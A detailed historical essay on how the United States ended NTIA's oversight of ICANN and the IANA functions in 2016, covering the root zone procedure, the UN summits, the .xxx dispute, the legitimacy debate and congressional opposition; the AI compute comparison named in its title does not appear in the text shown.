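# The 2016 handover of US oversight of internet names and numbers, and whether oversight of AI compute could follow it

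## What the United States controlled before 2016

Until 1 October 2016, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, had to approve every change to the root zone, the master list of the internet's top-level domains (.com, .org, .br) and the servers responsible for each. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit, received and checked requests for changes under a contract with NTIA, and the US company Verisign edited the list under a separate agreement. NTIA's daily role was close to clerical, but the contract gave it considerably more power because NTIA could also decide which organization did ICANN's job. Other governments objected to one state holding this position, and in 2016 the United States let the contract lapse.

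### Names, numbers and protocol parameters

Any device that connects directly to the internet needs an IP address, a number that no other such device is using. The older standard, IPv4, uses 32-bit numbers, which allow about 4.3 billion addresses. The newer IPv6 allows far more. People find names easier than numbers, so the domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.org into the address of a machine.

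When someone types example.org into a browser, a server called a resolver, usually run by the user's internet provider, translates the name into an address by working from right to left. If it has no stored answer, it queries one of the root servers, which hold copies of the root zone, for the location of the .org servers. It then queries a .org server for the location of the example.org servers, and queries one of those for the address. The root zone supplies only the first step. Whoever runs .org manages the names under it, and NTIA had no say in that. But if the entry for .org vanished from the root zone, every name under it would stop working as resolvers' stored answers expired.

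Protocol parameters are the codes that let programs by different makers understand each other. Port 21, for instance, stands for file transfer, and the number is useful only because everyone's software gives it the same meaning.

All three sets of records began with one person. The ICANN Security and Stability Advisory Committee's *Overview and History of the IANA Functions* (2014), by a group of specialists who advise ICANN's board, traces them to May 1972, when Jon Postel, a graduate student in Los Angeles, proposed "a czar (me?)" to hand out numbers on the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET. Postel did the job for 26 years, mostly as an unwritten part of research projects that the US Department of Defense paid for. The work acquired a name, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, long before it had an organisation or a contract of its own. Hence the term "IANA functions", of which there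 are three:

- Root zone management: keeping the list of top-level domains, their servers and the contact details of those who run them.
- Number allocation: handing large blocks of IP addresses to five regional registries, which pass them on to network operators.
- Protocol parameters: registering the codes that internet standards call for.

(The contract also covered two special-purpose domains, .arpa and .int.)

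US oversight mattered to very different degrees for numbers, protocol parameters and the root zone. For numbers, all five regional registries had to agree on a global policy before ICANN ratified it, and the free IPv4 blocks ran out in February 2011 anyway. For protocol parameters, a 2000 memorandum bound ICANN to follow instructions from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body of engineers that writes internet standards. For the root zone, ICANN both made and carried out policy, and NTIA approved each change. The ICANN Security and Stability Advisory Committee called the root zone function by far the most politically sensitive of the functions, partly because many governments regard their country's domain as a national resource.

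### ICANN and two forms of governance

A board of directors governs ICANN, but three bodies called supporting organisations draft most of its policy. The first deals with generic domains such as .com, and brings together the companies that run and sell domain names, trademark owners, other businesses, internet providers and non-commercial users. The second consists of the operators of country domains, and the third represents the regional address registries. Before the handover, the supporting organisations chose six of the board's sixteen voting members. A nominating committee chose eight, the committee for individual users chose one, and the chief executive held the remaining seat.

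Four advisory committees can comment on the board's pending decisions. They represent governments, individual internet users, root server operators, and security specialists. Governments take part in ICANN through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which sends a non-voting liaison to the board. The United States is a member of the GAC alongside every other member state.

This is multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, users, civil society and governments all take part in making rules, without a treaty body above them. In intergovernmental governance, the main alternative, states make the rules through a treaty or an international organisation and at most consult other parties. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency whose member states negotiate treaties on telephone and radio traffic, works this way. Before 2016, ICANN fitted neither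 description perfectly. Its internal rule-making was multistakeholder, but one participating government, the United States, also held a contract that no other participant had. The Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's own research staff, conceded in *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016) that this arguably gave the United States more influence over ICANN than other governments had.

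### One change, from request to root servers

If the operator of .br, Brazil's country domain, had wanted to move it to new servers in 2014, someone would have had to change the server addresses listed in the root zone. Until then, resolvers worldwide would have continued to send queries to the old servers. The ICANN Security and Stability Advisory Committee described the procedure used at the time to make such changes.

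1. The operator logged in to a web system that ICANN, NTIA and Verisign shared, filled in the new server details and submitted the request to ICANN.
2. ICANN checked that the domain's administrative and technical contacts both agreed. Its staff, largely by means of software, also tested whether the new servers met a published technical baseline.
3. ICANN forwarded the request to NTIA and sent a copy to Verisign, which could not yet act on it.
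4. An NTIA official logged in, checked whether ICANN had followed established policies and procedures, and authorised the change. The authorisation released it to Verisign.
5. Verisign edited the root zone file, added a digital signature that lets resolvers detect tampering, and placed the new edition on its distribution servers, which it did twice a day. The thirteen root servers copied the file from there.
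6. Verisign reported completion to ICANN and NTIA. ICANN confirmed that the new entry was live and told the operator in Brazil.

The signature in the fifth step depended on the same three parties. ICANN held a master key, which it had generated in July 2010 at a public ceremony with outside witnesses, and used it to sign Verisign's working key. NTIA had to authorise the signed key before Verisign could use it to sign the root zone.

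For a few domains, ICANN's staff had to take extra steps, such as contacting a particular ministry or obtaining an exemption for a party under sanctions. Usually, though, the delays came from tracking down the contacts and getting everyone's consent. NTIA did not review whether Brazil should have new servers, or which ones.

Moving a domain to a new operator was more delicate. Both the outgoing and incoming operators had to confirm the transfer, and a 1994 policy document by Postel required evidence that the local internet community supported it. When a government demanded a transfer that local users opposed, ICANN usually waited for agreement, which could take years. ICANN decided these disputes, and NTIA then reviewed how it had reached its decision. Even so, a government that wanted control of its own country's domain needed a US official's signature, which could easily look to outsiders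 like US control over the domain.

### Contracts instead of a statute

No act of Congress gave the US government authority over the domain name system. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government had a role because the Department of Defense had built the network from which the internet grew, and because the government had paid for much of the infrastructure, mostly through contractors. By 2016, only a handful of agreements remained of that role.

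| NTIA's agreement | Other party | What it covered | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agreement | Verisign (Network Solutions until 2000) | Editing, publishing and distributing the root zone file | 1998–2016 for these duties |
| IANA functions contract | ICANN | Carrying out the IANA functions | 2000–2016, in five successive contracts |
| Memorandum of Understanding, from 2006 the Joint Project Agreement | ICANN | Transfer of policy-making and management to ICANN, under US supervision | 1998–2009 |
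| Affirmation of Commitments | ICANN | Regular reviews of ICANN's conduct | From 2009 |

The agreement with Verisign was the older of the two that governed the root zone. An October 1998 amendment, published by NTIA (1998), kept Network Solutions in charge of the primary root server. It also provided for the company to recognise a new non-profit corporation once the US government had done so, which left the choice of corporation to the government. According to NTIA's *Verisign Cooperative Agreement*, an overview of the agreement's history, the company went on editing and distributing the root zone file on these terms until 2016. The contract with ICANN expressly withheld any authority to alter the file. ICANN and Verisign had no direct agreement with each other about root zone management. Their roles were connected only through NTIA, so the agency could not withdraw until someone had written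 such an agreement.

The United States had said from the beginning that it intended to give up its oversight. In January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of the root servers outside the US government, asking them to copy the root zone from his own server instead of the one at Network Solutions, and control of the root moved for a few days. Postel called it a technical experiment and reversed it on 3 February, after angry objections from Washington. Snyder, Komaitis and Robachevsky (2017), in *The History of IANA*, a timeline for the non-profit Internet Society, judge that the episode hastened the creation of ICANN by showing how much depended on one person.

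In June 1998 NTIA published its policy, known as the White Paper, after receiving more than 650 comments on a draft. The White Paper called for a private non-profit corporation, headquartered in the United States, to take over the IANA functions and the policy for new domains. It ruled out control of the corporation by governments or an intergovernmental body. NTIA expected the US role to end before September 2000.

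ICANN was formed that autumn, and in November NTIA signed a memorandum with it that was meant to run until the same date. Instead, the memorandum went through seven amendments, became the Joint Project Agreement in 2006, and expired only in September 2009. Until then, the Department of Commerce supervised ICANN as an organisation and, as Snyder and colleagues put it, could "fire" it. The Affirmation of Commitments ended this supervision. In it, ICANN and NTIA agreed to periodic reviews of ICANN's accountability and transparency, the security of the domain name system, the public register of domain holders, and competition and consumer trust. Either side could withdraw from the agreement at any time.

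Even people who had worked with ICANN for years confused this line of agreements with the IANA contract. Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific address registry, wrote in CircleID's *How Did We Get Here?* (2016) that the US role had ended because the government did not renew the Affirmation. Steve Crocker, who then chaired ICANN's board, corrected him in a comment, writing that there had always been two parallel relationships and that the one that lapsed on 1 October 2016 was the procurement contract. The distinction matters because the United States had already given up general supervision of ICANN by 2009, with little controversy outside specialist circles, but kept control of the IANA functions for another seven years.

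### Approving a change and replacing the contractor

NTIA's control consisted of the power to withhold approval from a particular change and the separate power to give the contract to someone other than ICANN.

The Congressional Research Service found that NTIA had the authority to refuse changes but had never done so. Defenders of the arrangement could add that NTIA reviewed only whether procedure had been followed. A sceptical commentator in CircleID's *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* argued that NTIA was still free to bypass ICANN and send instructions directly to Verisign, and would have to do so if Congress or the president ordered it. The commentator also believed that NTIA had already overridden ICANN over .us, the American country domain. That is only a belief, and it fits poorly with the official record of no refusals, but the argument about orders from Congress or the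 president does not depend on it. NTIA built its record under the governments of the day. A later government might have made different demands, and neither Brazil nor anyone else could have forced NTIA to keep approving changes.

This power still had a practical limit. The root servers belonged to a dozen organisations, and the same commentator noted that no law compelled these organisations to copy Verisign's file. If NTIA had ordered the removal of a country's domain, some operators might have kept serving the old version. That could have created two conflicting root zones, which nobody wanted. Postel's experiment in 1998 had shown that such a split was possible.

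NTIA did use the second power, or at least threatened to. For years it had renewed ICANN's contract without competition, which the US Department of Commerce (2006) justified by calling ICANN "uniquely qualified". For the next contract, NTIA consulted publicly and then, in November 2011, invited bids. It could dictate detailed terms in the tender (NTIA, 2011) even though the contract's price was zero dollars. The contractor could charge others for its services, but only at rates the government approved. It had to be a US-owned company or an accredited US university, and to keep its main operations in the United States. Staff who carried out the IANA functions could not advocate related policies. The contractor also needed a plan for handing everything over to a successor.

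Before recommending a new generic domain, the contractor had to document that ICANN had followed its own rules and that the process had supported the global public interest. This clause was especially awkward for ICANN, which would be certifying its own work if it won the contract and would otherwise have to satisfy an outside contractor before any domain it had approved could enter the root zone.

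On 10 March 2012 NTIA cancelled the tender, explaining that it had received "no proposals that met the requirements requested by the global community". Its notice listed the requirements it had added after the consultation, including a structural separation of policy-making from operations, a company-wide policy on conflicts of interest and more respect for the laws of individual countries. ICANN was about to hold a public meeting and was taking applications for new top-level domains. Ermert's *US Government Re-Issues Call For Bids To Manage Internet Root Zone* (2012) reported that observers saw the announcement as a rebuff. NTIA extended the existing contract by six months, which iTnews' *ICANN's grip over IANA in danger* described as a "stay of execution".

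ICANN kept the contract. NTIA's *IANA Functions Contract*, the agency's own list of the contracts, records a second tender on 16 April 2012 and an award to ICANN on 2 July. The new contract ran for three years from October 2012, and NTIA could extend it twice, by two years each time. The improvements announced in NTIA's *Commerce Department Awards Contract for Management of Key Internet Functions to ICANN* (2012) were much the same as the requirements in the cancellation notice, which suggests that ICANN, rather than NTIA, gave way between March and July.

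The threat's credibility is harder to judge because accounts differ on whether ICANN had any competitors. Ermert wrote that many people believed ICANN was the only bidder. *ICANN Falls Short on IANA Contract Requirements*, by FairWinds Partners, a consultancy that advises companies on domain names, reported four bids, including ICANN's. NTIA's notice gave no number. In any case, the rule on US ownership kept the number of bidders small. The 2012 tender is therefore good evidence that NTIA could use the contract to extract concessions from ICANN, but weak evidence that it had a replacement ready.

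Of the two powers, the ability to move the contract did more to keep ICANN in check. The Congressional Research Service recorded that internet users and companies saw the US role as a "backstop" in case ICANN went bankrupt, failed in its duties or came under the influence of a single interest. Moving the contract to another organization might have helped in those situations, but refusing one server change would not have helped much.

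### By what right

Arguments about this arrangement were usually about its legitimacy, a word with two meanings that are easily confused. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make binding decisions for others, and in the descriptive sense if the people it affects believe it has that right. A body can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. American companies that relied on the root zone may have trusted NTIA completely, but their trust would not by itself have given a US agency any right over Brazil's domain. A body may also have the right to decide but fail to convince anyone that it does.

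People in these debates also often treat participation, fair procedure and good results as substitutes for legitimacy. ICANN let almost anybody take part, but that does not show that the participants may bind the billions of people who did not. NTIA reviewed only procedure, so it could establish that ICANN had followed its rules but not who was entitled to make them. The old system's results were very good, in that the root zone worked and NTIA turned nothing down. Each of these is a reason someone might give for accepting a body's authority, but people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether the reasons suffice, separately or together. For example, a government could accept that NTIA had behaved impeccably for eighteen years and still question its right to be in charge.

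## Why one state's oversight was contested

Governments took the question of US oversight to the United Nations in 2003, when the World Summit on the Information Society opened in Geneva. NTIA had never refused a change to the root zone, so critics could not point to a country it had harmed. They objected instead to the United States having the power to refuse. In 2005 a dispute over a domain for pornography showed that NTIA could influence ICANN without formally refusing anything.

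### The UN summits of 2003 and 2005

The heads of state and government in Geneva agreed that the management of the internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", and should fully involve governments, companies, civil society and international organisations. They disagreed about whether the existing institutions met this standard, and asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group before the summit's second session, in Tunis. Its forty members came from governments, business and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. According to IP-Watch, a news service on intellectual property policy, the United States opted out to avoid having to agree to the final report.

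The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) began its list of priority issues with "unilateral control by the United States Government". It attributed this control to history and did not accuse NTIA of misusing it. The members agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role in governing the internet. They could not agree on a replacement, so they put forward four models:

- A Global Internet Council of governments, anchored in the UN, would take over the role of the US Department of Commerce, including oversight of additions to and deletions from the root zone. ICANN would answer to the council, which companies and civil society would advise.
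- No new body would oversee ICANN. The GAC might gain influence, and a new forum would let everyone discuss internet policy on an equal footing.
- An International Internet Council would deal with questions of national interest, with governments in the lead. ICANN would also receive a host-country agreement, which typically shields an international organisation from some of the laws of the state where it sits.
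- A council of governments would set public policy and appoint a committee to oversee a reformed ICANN, which the private sector would still lead. A separate forum would bring governments, companies and civil society together for discussion.

Three of these models would have put governments in charge of oversight. The model without an oversight body left open who would approve root zone changes, so the United States could have accepted it and kept the contract.

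Shortly before the working group's report came out, the US government announced in NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (30 June 2005) that it would "maintain its historic role" in authorising root zone changes. It justified this by the need for stability in a system on which the world economy relied. It also conceded that other states had legitimate sovereignty concerns about their own country domains. In *The Future US Role in Internet Governance* (2005), the Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars, welcomed the clear statement of policy but replied that the debate had moved on and that US policy had to change too.

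In November the governments agreed in Tunis on a text that both sides could accept. The World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) committed them to the view that all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility" in international internet governance. They also agreed that countries should stay out of decisions about another country's domain, which was hard to reconcile with a US official approving changes to Brazil's .br.

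Other paragraphs favoured the United States. The governments acknowledged that the existing arrangements had worked effectively. They called for "enhanced cooperation" among themselves on public policy, but excluded day-to-day technical matters that did not affect it, and NTIA could describe its checks on the root zone as such a matter. The Internet Governance Forum, the only new institution created at Tunis, had no power of oversight. The United States thus kept the contract, even though its critics had obtained the principle of equality.

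### The dispute over .xxx

In 2004 the company ICM Registry applied to ICANN to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. Independent evaluators advised against it, partly because the rules for this kind of domain required a clearly defined community and they could not find one. ICANN's board gave ICM a chance to respond and, on 1 June 2005, voted six to three to negotiate a contract.

At first, officials at the Department of Commerce seemed content with .xxx, judging by 88 pages of internal documents that ICM later obtained. Mueller's research group analysed them in the Internet Governance Project's *Review of Documents Released under the Freedom of Information Act* (2006). In June an adviser at the department asked colleagues for talking points on why .xxx was a good thing. Officials told conservative campaign groups that NTIA had no authority over the substance of domain names, and gave them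 contact details for ICANN's executives. But the campaign continued, and by August the department had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails, many with identical text.

On 11 August 2005 Michael Gallagher, then head of NTIA, wrote to ICANN's chairman about this correspondence and asked the board to allow more time before it acted. The board, which had been due to vote on the contract five days later, instead sent its staff back to negotiate further terms. ICANN rejected the application in May 2006.

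Gallagher's letter contained no order, but his agency had to approve any new entry in the root zone. No other government could threaten to withhold that approval. ICM took ICANN to arbitration. In the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Declaration of the Independent Review Panel* (2010), three arbitrators noted signs that the department would have kept .xxx out of the root if the US government did not approve of it.

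It is harder to say whether US pressure decided the outcome. Brazil, Denmark and other members of the GAC had raised concerns about .xxx in July, when the American delegate was still arguing that it was too late to object. Sweden opposed the domain because it considered pornography incompatible with gender equality, and in the same letter it strongly supported making ICANN independent of the US government. But the Internet Governance Project found that from August onwards NTIA had systematically called GAC members to urge them to write against .xxx, so the US may have prompted some of the later foreign opposition. The department also persuaded news organisations to remove references to its role in approving domains.

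The arbitrators' majority found that the board had already accepted in June 2005 that ICM met the criteria. ICANN (2010) accepted that finding, and its board approved the domain in 2011. This time the request to block it came from Europe. According to Hogan Lovells' *Further Notice of Inquiry on IANA's future contract published* (2011), Neelie Kroes, the European commissioner for digital policy, wrote to the US Secretary of Commerce on 6 April to ask for .xxx to be held back while governments raised their concerns. Lawrence Strickling, who by then headed NTIA, replied on 20 April that he shared her disappointment with ICANN but would not reverse its decision (TheDomains, *Here Is the Letter the EU Sent to the US*, 2011). According to Domain Incite, a news site on the domain name industry, NTIA had told Verisign to add .xxx nine days after Kroes wrote, before Strickling replied.

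NTIA obstructed a domain that ICANN's board had backed, then admitted it under the next president, although neither NTIA nor the European Commission wanted it. NTIA had the same power over the root zone both times, and foreign governments had no way of knowing how the next administration would use it.

### Dubai, Montevideo and São Paulo

The argument returned in December 2012, when members of the International Telecommunication Union met in Dubai to revise a treaty on international telecommunications. Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who runs the Internet Governance Project, told Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, that other governments beat the Americans "over the head" with the contradiction that the United States recommended governance without governments in charge but reserved a special power for its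 own. Drazek, Carter and colleagues, seven participants in the later handover, recall that the member states debated a resolution that would have encouraged more government control over internet policy, but did not reach agreement.

Most delegations at the conference signed the revised treaty, while the United States and most European countries refused. The treaty did not change the IANA contract, and governments had other reasons for signing or refusing, so the signatures are only a rough measure of how many governments opposed US oversight.

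Six months later, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had taken from the agency. The documents revealed vast surveillance of internet traffic, none of which involved ICANN. The root zone is a public list of servers and does not carry messages, so controlling it would not have helped the NSA read them. Mueller nevertheless thought it "not entirely unfair" to link the surveillance politically to US control of the root zone, since both concerned what the United States did with its position at the centre of the internet.

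On 7 October 2013 the leaders of ten organisations that coordinate the internet's technical infrastructure met in Uruguay. They included the heads of ICANN, the IETF and all five regional address registries. In W3C's *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (2013), they expressed strong concern about surveillance and called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions", so that all governments could take part on an equal footing. Diplomats had been asking for this for a decade, and now ICANN, NTIA's own contractor, was asking for it too.

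In *The core Internet institutions abandon the US Government*, Mueller (2013) read the statement as a break with three decades of American dominance. The statement's wording was milder, since the signatories did not name the United States, mention the contract or set a date. A commentator in ISOC Slovenia's *The Core Internet Institutions Abandon the US Government* at first thought it might be a declaration of independence, but became confused when US ambassador Danny Sepulveda seemed to endorse it. NTIA, which held the contract, had made no similar comment.

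Brazil then invited governments, companies, engineers and civil society to NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo in April 2014. Speakers queued in separate lines for governments, business and civil society, and the lines took turns at the microphone. According to Mueller, the Brazilians supported state sovereignty but thought that, for consistency, the United States had to give up its oversight role if ICANN was to be a multistakeholder body. NTIA had already announced in March that it intended to do this, so only the prospect of the meeting could have influenced that decision.

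### What the critics objected to

Most of the diplomatic argument was about the unequal standing of states. No other government could hold NTIA's position, however well NTIA behaved, so the objection concerns legitimacy in the normative sense. The usual answer was that Americans had built and paid for the early internet. That explains how the United States came to hold the power, but it is a poor reason for keeping it once most users live elsewhere. Equality does not settle what should come next, however, because states are equal whether they all share a power or none of them has it.

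Some governments also had reason to fear being cut off. A country whose banks, ministries and newspapers use its own domain would suffer badly if that domain were removed from the root zone. The United States had never removed a country's domain for political reasons, and the root server operators might have resisted if it had tried. The .xxx affair is weak evidence for the fear, because keeping out a new domain disconnects nobody. The fear rested on Washington's ability to remove a domain, which was probably enough for a state on bad terms with the United States, since past restraint is least reliable in a serious conflict.

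People outside the United States also complained that NTIA did not answer to them. In 2005 American campaigners could contact the Department of Commerce and get a congressman's office involved, and the administration had reason to care about their votes. Internet users in Indonesia or Nigeria had none of this leverage, though the agency's decisions affected them just as much. The Internet Governance Project concluded from the affair that no national government could be expected to keep domestic politics out of its supervision of the internet. Giving every state an equal say would not fully resolve the complaint about accountability, because someone whose government censors the internet gains little when that government gets a vote on the root zone.

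The surveillance disclosures damaged legitimacy in the descriptive sense, the belief that the United States was fit for the role. They prove little about oversight of the root zone, because NTIA and the NSA are different agencies and ending the contract would not have stopped any interception. But the case for US oversight had always depended on trusting the US government to restrain itself where foreigners could not check its conduct, and the disclosures gave them a reason to doubt that it would.

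### The case for keeping US oversight

Defenders of the arrangement could justify it without showing that the United States deserved its role, by arguing that somebody had to be able to discipline or replace ICANN and that nobody safer was available. ICANN's early history considerably strengthens their case. Mueller, a long-standing critic of US control, told Hendrix that ICANN delayed the board elections it had promised, reduced the number of elected seats, excluded the critics who won those seats from decisions and finally abolished the elections. Without NTIA's oversight, a board like that would have answered to hardly anyone, and companies or governments with enough persistence might have captured it.

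Several of the governments that wanted more influence censored the internet at home. If they had helped decide which domains existed and on what terms companies ran them, they could have pressed for rules against content they disliked. US oversight was a plausible barrier to this because the US constitution strongly protects speech. The best evidence comes from 2011, when NTIA let .xxx, a lawful domain, into the root because ICANN had approved it, even though NTIA and many members of the GAC disliked it. A council of governments would very probably have kept it out. The root zone had also worked reliably throughout the period of US oversight, and any new arrangement would have carried some risk.

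This is a good argument against handing the root zone to a council of governments. It is a weaker argument for permanent US control, because in 2005 the US government interfered more effectively than any other with a domain for lawful speech. The Internet Governance Project added that an agency able to reverse its position within three weeks was an odd choice to guarantee stability.

NTIA's restraint had limits even in 2011. That summer it published draft terms for the next IANA contract, which would require the contractor to document that each new domain had "consensus support from relevant stakeholders". Hogan Lovells reported that some readers saw this as an attempt to give the GAC a veto. The firm itself suspected that it was a discreet way to restore influence to governments, including the US government.

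### Three remedies compared

By 2013, three broad options were under discussion: the United States could keep its role, pass it to an intergovernmental body or pass it to a multistakeholder one. Each option would address a different set of the objections.

| Objection | Keep US oversight | Intergovernmental body | Multistakeholder body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal standing of states | Remains | Governments share the power | No government holds the power |
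| Cutting a country off | One government could order it | A group of governments could order it | No government approves changes, though ICANN stays under US law |
| Accountability to users elsewhere | They have no formal say | They depend on their own governments | They can take part directly, if they have the time and money |
| Distrust after the disclosures | Remains | Users must trust many governments instead | NTIA leaves, but users must trust ICANN |

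An intergovernmental body would have met the demand for equality most directly, but its supporters had not resolved the problems it would create. Under the working group's first model, the council would have overseen deletions from the root zone and transfers of country domains between operators, which would have done little to reassure a country with many enemies. These powers would also have been hard to reconcile with the agreement in Tunis that states should not be involved in decisions about each other's domains. Companies, engineers and users, who had done most of the work of running the system, would have become advisers.

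The multistakeholder option made states equal by taking a privilege away from the United States, without giving the others any new authority. That suited governments whose main complaint was the American privilege, but disappointed those that took another line of the World Summit on the Information Society's text literally, which says that policy authority over the internet is "the sovereign right of States".

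The option's practical weakness was that ICANN would lose its only outside supervisor. Participation alone could not make up for this. Mueller himself concedes that taking part takes time and money, so specialists and companies with a commercial stake do most of it. The option's merit therefore depended on whatever new powers the community gained over ICANN's board.

### Why Washington let go

Mueller's *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025) is a history of the end of US control. According to the summary in the Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), Mueller sees the handover as the gradual realisation of a late-1990s idea that a global internet community should govern names and numbers independently of states. The US government kept control for so long partly because ICANN was unstable and poorly accountable in its early years. Its continued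 control set off a conflict over sovereignty that the UN summits failed to settle.

In the interview with Hendrix, Mueller dated the turning point to the end of 2012. He said that after the confrontation in Dubai, the Obama administration "somehow" became convinced that the best way to resolve the contradiction was to keep the promise the United States had made in 1998. Snowden's disclosures then added to the pressure. Drazek and colleagues describe much the same sequence, but their account is not independent confirmation, because Mueller is one of the seven and all of them had worked on the handover.

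A less idealistic explanation is American self-interest, and the evidence for it predates Dubai. In December 2010 Strickling, the NTIA chief, met ICANN's board and criticised it for opaque decision-making and an apparent lack of respect for the GAC, according to a transcript used in Domain Incite's *How the US shaped the new ICANN*. Washington evidently wanted other governments to have fewer grievances against ICANN. A year later, Strickling refused when advertisers and trademark owners pressed Washington to stop ICANN from introducing hundreds of new domains. In a speech that ICANNWiki quotes, he warned that such requests gave "ammunition" to countries looking to justify their own restrictions on the internet. Murphy, who writes for Domain Incite, reported that Strickling also worried that overruling ICANN could end with the UN governing the internet.

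On this reading, the power over the root zone had become a liability by 2011. If NTIA used it, other states could cite the precedent, and even if NTIA merely kept it, they could keep complaining about it at UN meetings. The United States would lose little by giving it to a multistakeholder body, and would protect something it valued more, an internet that no intergovernmental organisation controlled. This is an inference from earlier remarks and fits them well, but Strickling did not give it as the reason for the 2014 decision.

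Snowden's disclosures likely had some influence on NTIA's decision, which was announced nine months after the first of them and five months after the Montevideo Statement. But they cannot explain why Washington chose this remedy, since by Mueller's own account they also revived the idea of technological sovereignty and some governments' desire for more national control. The contract's end date may also have affected the timing. Its first term was due to end in September 2015, so an announcement in March 2014 left eighteen months to design a successor.

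The terms of the announcement fit both Mueller's account and the one based on interests. NTIA said it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental body. A government protecting its interests would have insisted on this, but so would one keeping its word, because the White Paper had ruled out the same thing in 1998. The long delay also fits both accounts. The United States kept its role for well over a decade after its original deadline and moved only once that role had begun to damage it, which favours the explanation from interests. But ICANN was hardly fit to be left alone for much of that time, as Mueller would reply. Most plausibly, distrust of ICANN explains much of the delay and American interests explain the choice of remedy, while Snowden's disclosures made further delay more damaging.

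Drazek and colleagues recall that the announcement came largely as a surprise to ICANN's own community, and that many people who supported the handover in principle doubted whether ICANN was ready to operate without US oversight.

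## How the handover was negotiated and opposed

On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to give up its role and asked ICANN to convene companies, engineers, users and governments to draft a plan for replacing it. The plan needed broad support and had to satisfy four principles: support multistakeholder governance, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of those who relied on the IANA functions, and keep the internet open. NTIA also said it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental body.

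Only the ban on governments clearly excluded any plans, including the three models from the 2005 UN working group that would have put states in charge of oversight. The four principles were so general that almost any competent plan could arguably have met them, and NTIA would decide whether a plan did. Meanwhile, NTIA continued to approve root zone changes. The contract's first term ended in September 2015, which gave the drafters a deadline, but NTIA could extend the contract if they missed it.

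### Two linked negotiations

The drafters had to settle who would oversee the IANA functions and how anyone could discipline ICANN once the United States could no longer threaten to take away its contract. They worked on the two questions in parallel. According to the Congressional Research Service, NTIA regarded them as "directly linked" and would not end its oversight until both were answered.

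ICANN set up a coordination group for the IANA functions. Its 30 members came from 13 communities, including ICANN's own constituencies and outside bodies such as the standards engineers and the address registries. The group asked the people who worked with each of the three functions to draft a proposal, then combined the drafts. The five regional registries wrote the proposal for numbers, the IETF wrote the one for protocol parameters, and a working group from across ICANN wrote the one for names.

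The numbers and protocol proposals were ready in January 2015, but the names group missed the deadline. The registries and the IETF could hold ICANN to account through their existing agreements with it, but no outside party would have overseen ICANN's work on names after NTIA left. The names group's 19 appointed members and 115 other participants had to decide whether a new organisation should take over NTIA's role in the contract or whether ICANN should oversee the work itself, under stricter rules. They compromised on a new ICANN affiliate, later named Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which would carry out the functions under a contract with ICANN.

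Since ICANN would be supervising its own affiliate, a great deal depended on the accountability negotiations. ICANN's constituent bodies appointed the members of a second working group, who decided by consensus. Anyone else could attend and speak but not take part in decisions. The group tested its ideas against 37 imagined crises, such as ICANN's insolvency or its capture by a single interest.

The group also had to bargain with ICANN's board, which it was trying to restrain. In September 2015 the board objected to a draft known as the "Sole Membership Model" and suggested that it might be prudent to delay the handover if this was the only option. The group then chose a different model. Rosenzweig (2016) gave this account to a Senate subcommittee in *Protecting Internet Freedom*. He was a former Department of Homeland Security official who had taken part in the negotiations and wanted the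 handover postponed. The group left some contentious topics, including human rights and the law that should govern disputes with ICANN, for a second round of work after the handover.

In August 2015 NTIA postponed the handover by extending the contract a year, to 30 September 2016. Schaefer and Rosenzweig (2016), in *Government Blesses ICANN Transition*, attributed the delay to the difficulty of finding details that satisfied both the community and ICANN's board. The board sent the finished plan to NTIA on 10 March 2016.

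NTIA's head, Strickling (2016), said in *Testimony of The Honorable Lawrence E. Strickling* that the effort took more than 26,000 working hours, 33,000 emails and 600 meetings and calls. The hours equal about thirteen people working full time for a year. He put the legal fees at "millions of dollars" without giving a total.

ICANN rewrote its bylaws in May, and NTIA approved the plan on 9 June (NTIA, 2016). NTIA's finding that the plan supported multistakeholder governance was rather circular, because it rested on the plan having come from a multistakeholder process. NTIA also commissioned a review by outside specialists in corporate governance, who judged the risk of a takeover by governments or companies "extremely remote". On 16 August NTIA told ICANN that it would let the contract expire unless a significant obstacle arose. Two weeks later the Department of Commerce gave notice that it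 might still extend the contract by a year.

### Opposition in Congress

Congress had no formal part in the drafting, but it controlled NTIA's budget and could have passed a law to keep the contract in place. Its members tried to use both powers. Some also asked for advice from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Congressional Research Service recorded the main measures, including several riders (conditions attached to spending laws).

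| Measure | Intended effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DOTCOM Act, 2014 | No handover until GAO had reported on it | The House added it to a defence bill by 245 votes to 177, but the final law omitted it |
| DOTCOM Act, 2015 | No handover until 30 legislative days after NTIA had certified the plan to Congress | The House passed it by 378 votes to 25; the Senate version went to committee |
| Riders for fiscal years 2015 and 2016 | No use of NTIA's funds to give up its role | Became law |
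| Rider for fiscal year 2017 | The same | A House committee approved it, but the stopgap spending law of 29 September 2016 left it out |
| Protecting Internet Freedom Act, 2016 | No handover unless Congress authorised it by law | Did not pass before the contract expired |

To win a large House majority for the second DOTCOM Act, its sponsors dropped the wait for a GAO report and instead required NTIA to certify that the plan met the conditions NTIA had announced in 2014. Most of the House was therefore willing to accept a handover on NTIA's terms, provided Congress had time to look at the plan first. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas went much further with the Protecting Internet Freedom Act, which would have kept the US role in place unless Congress acted to end it.

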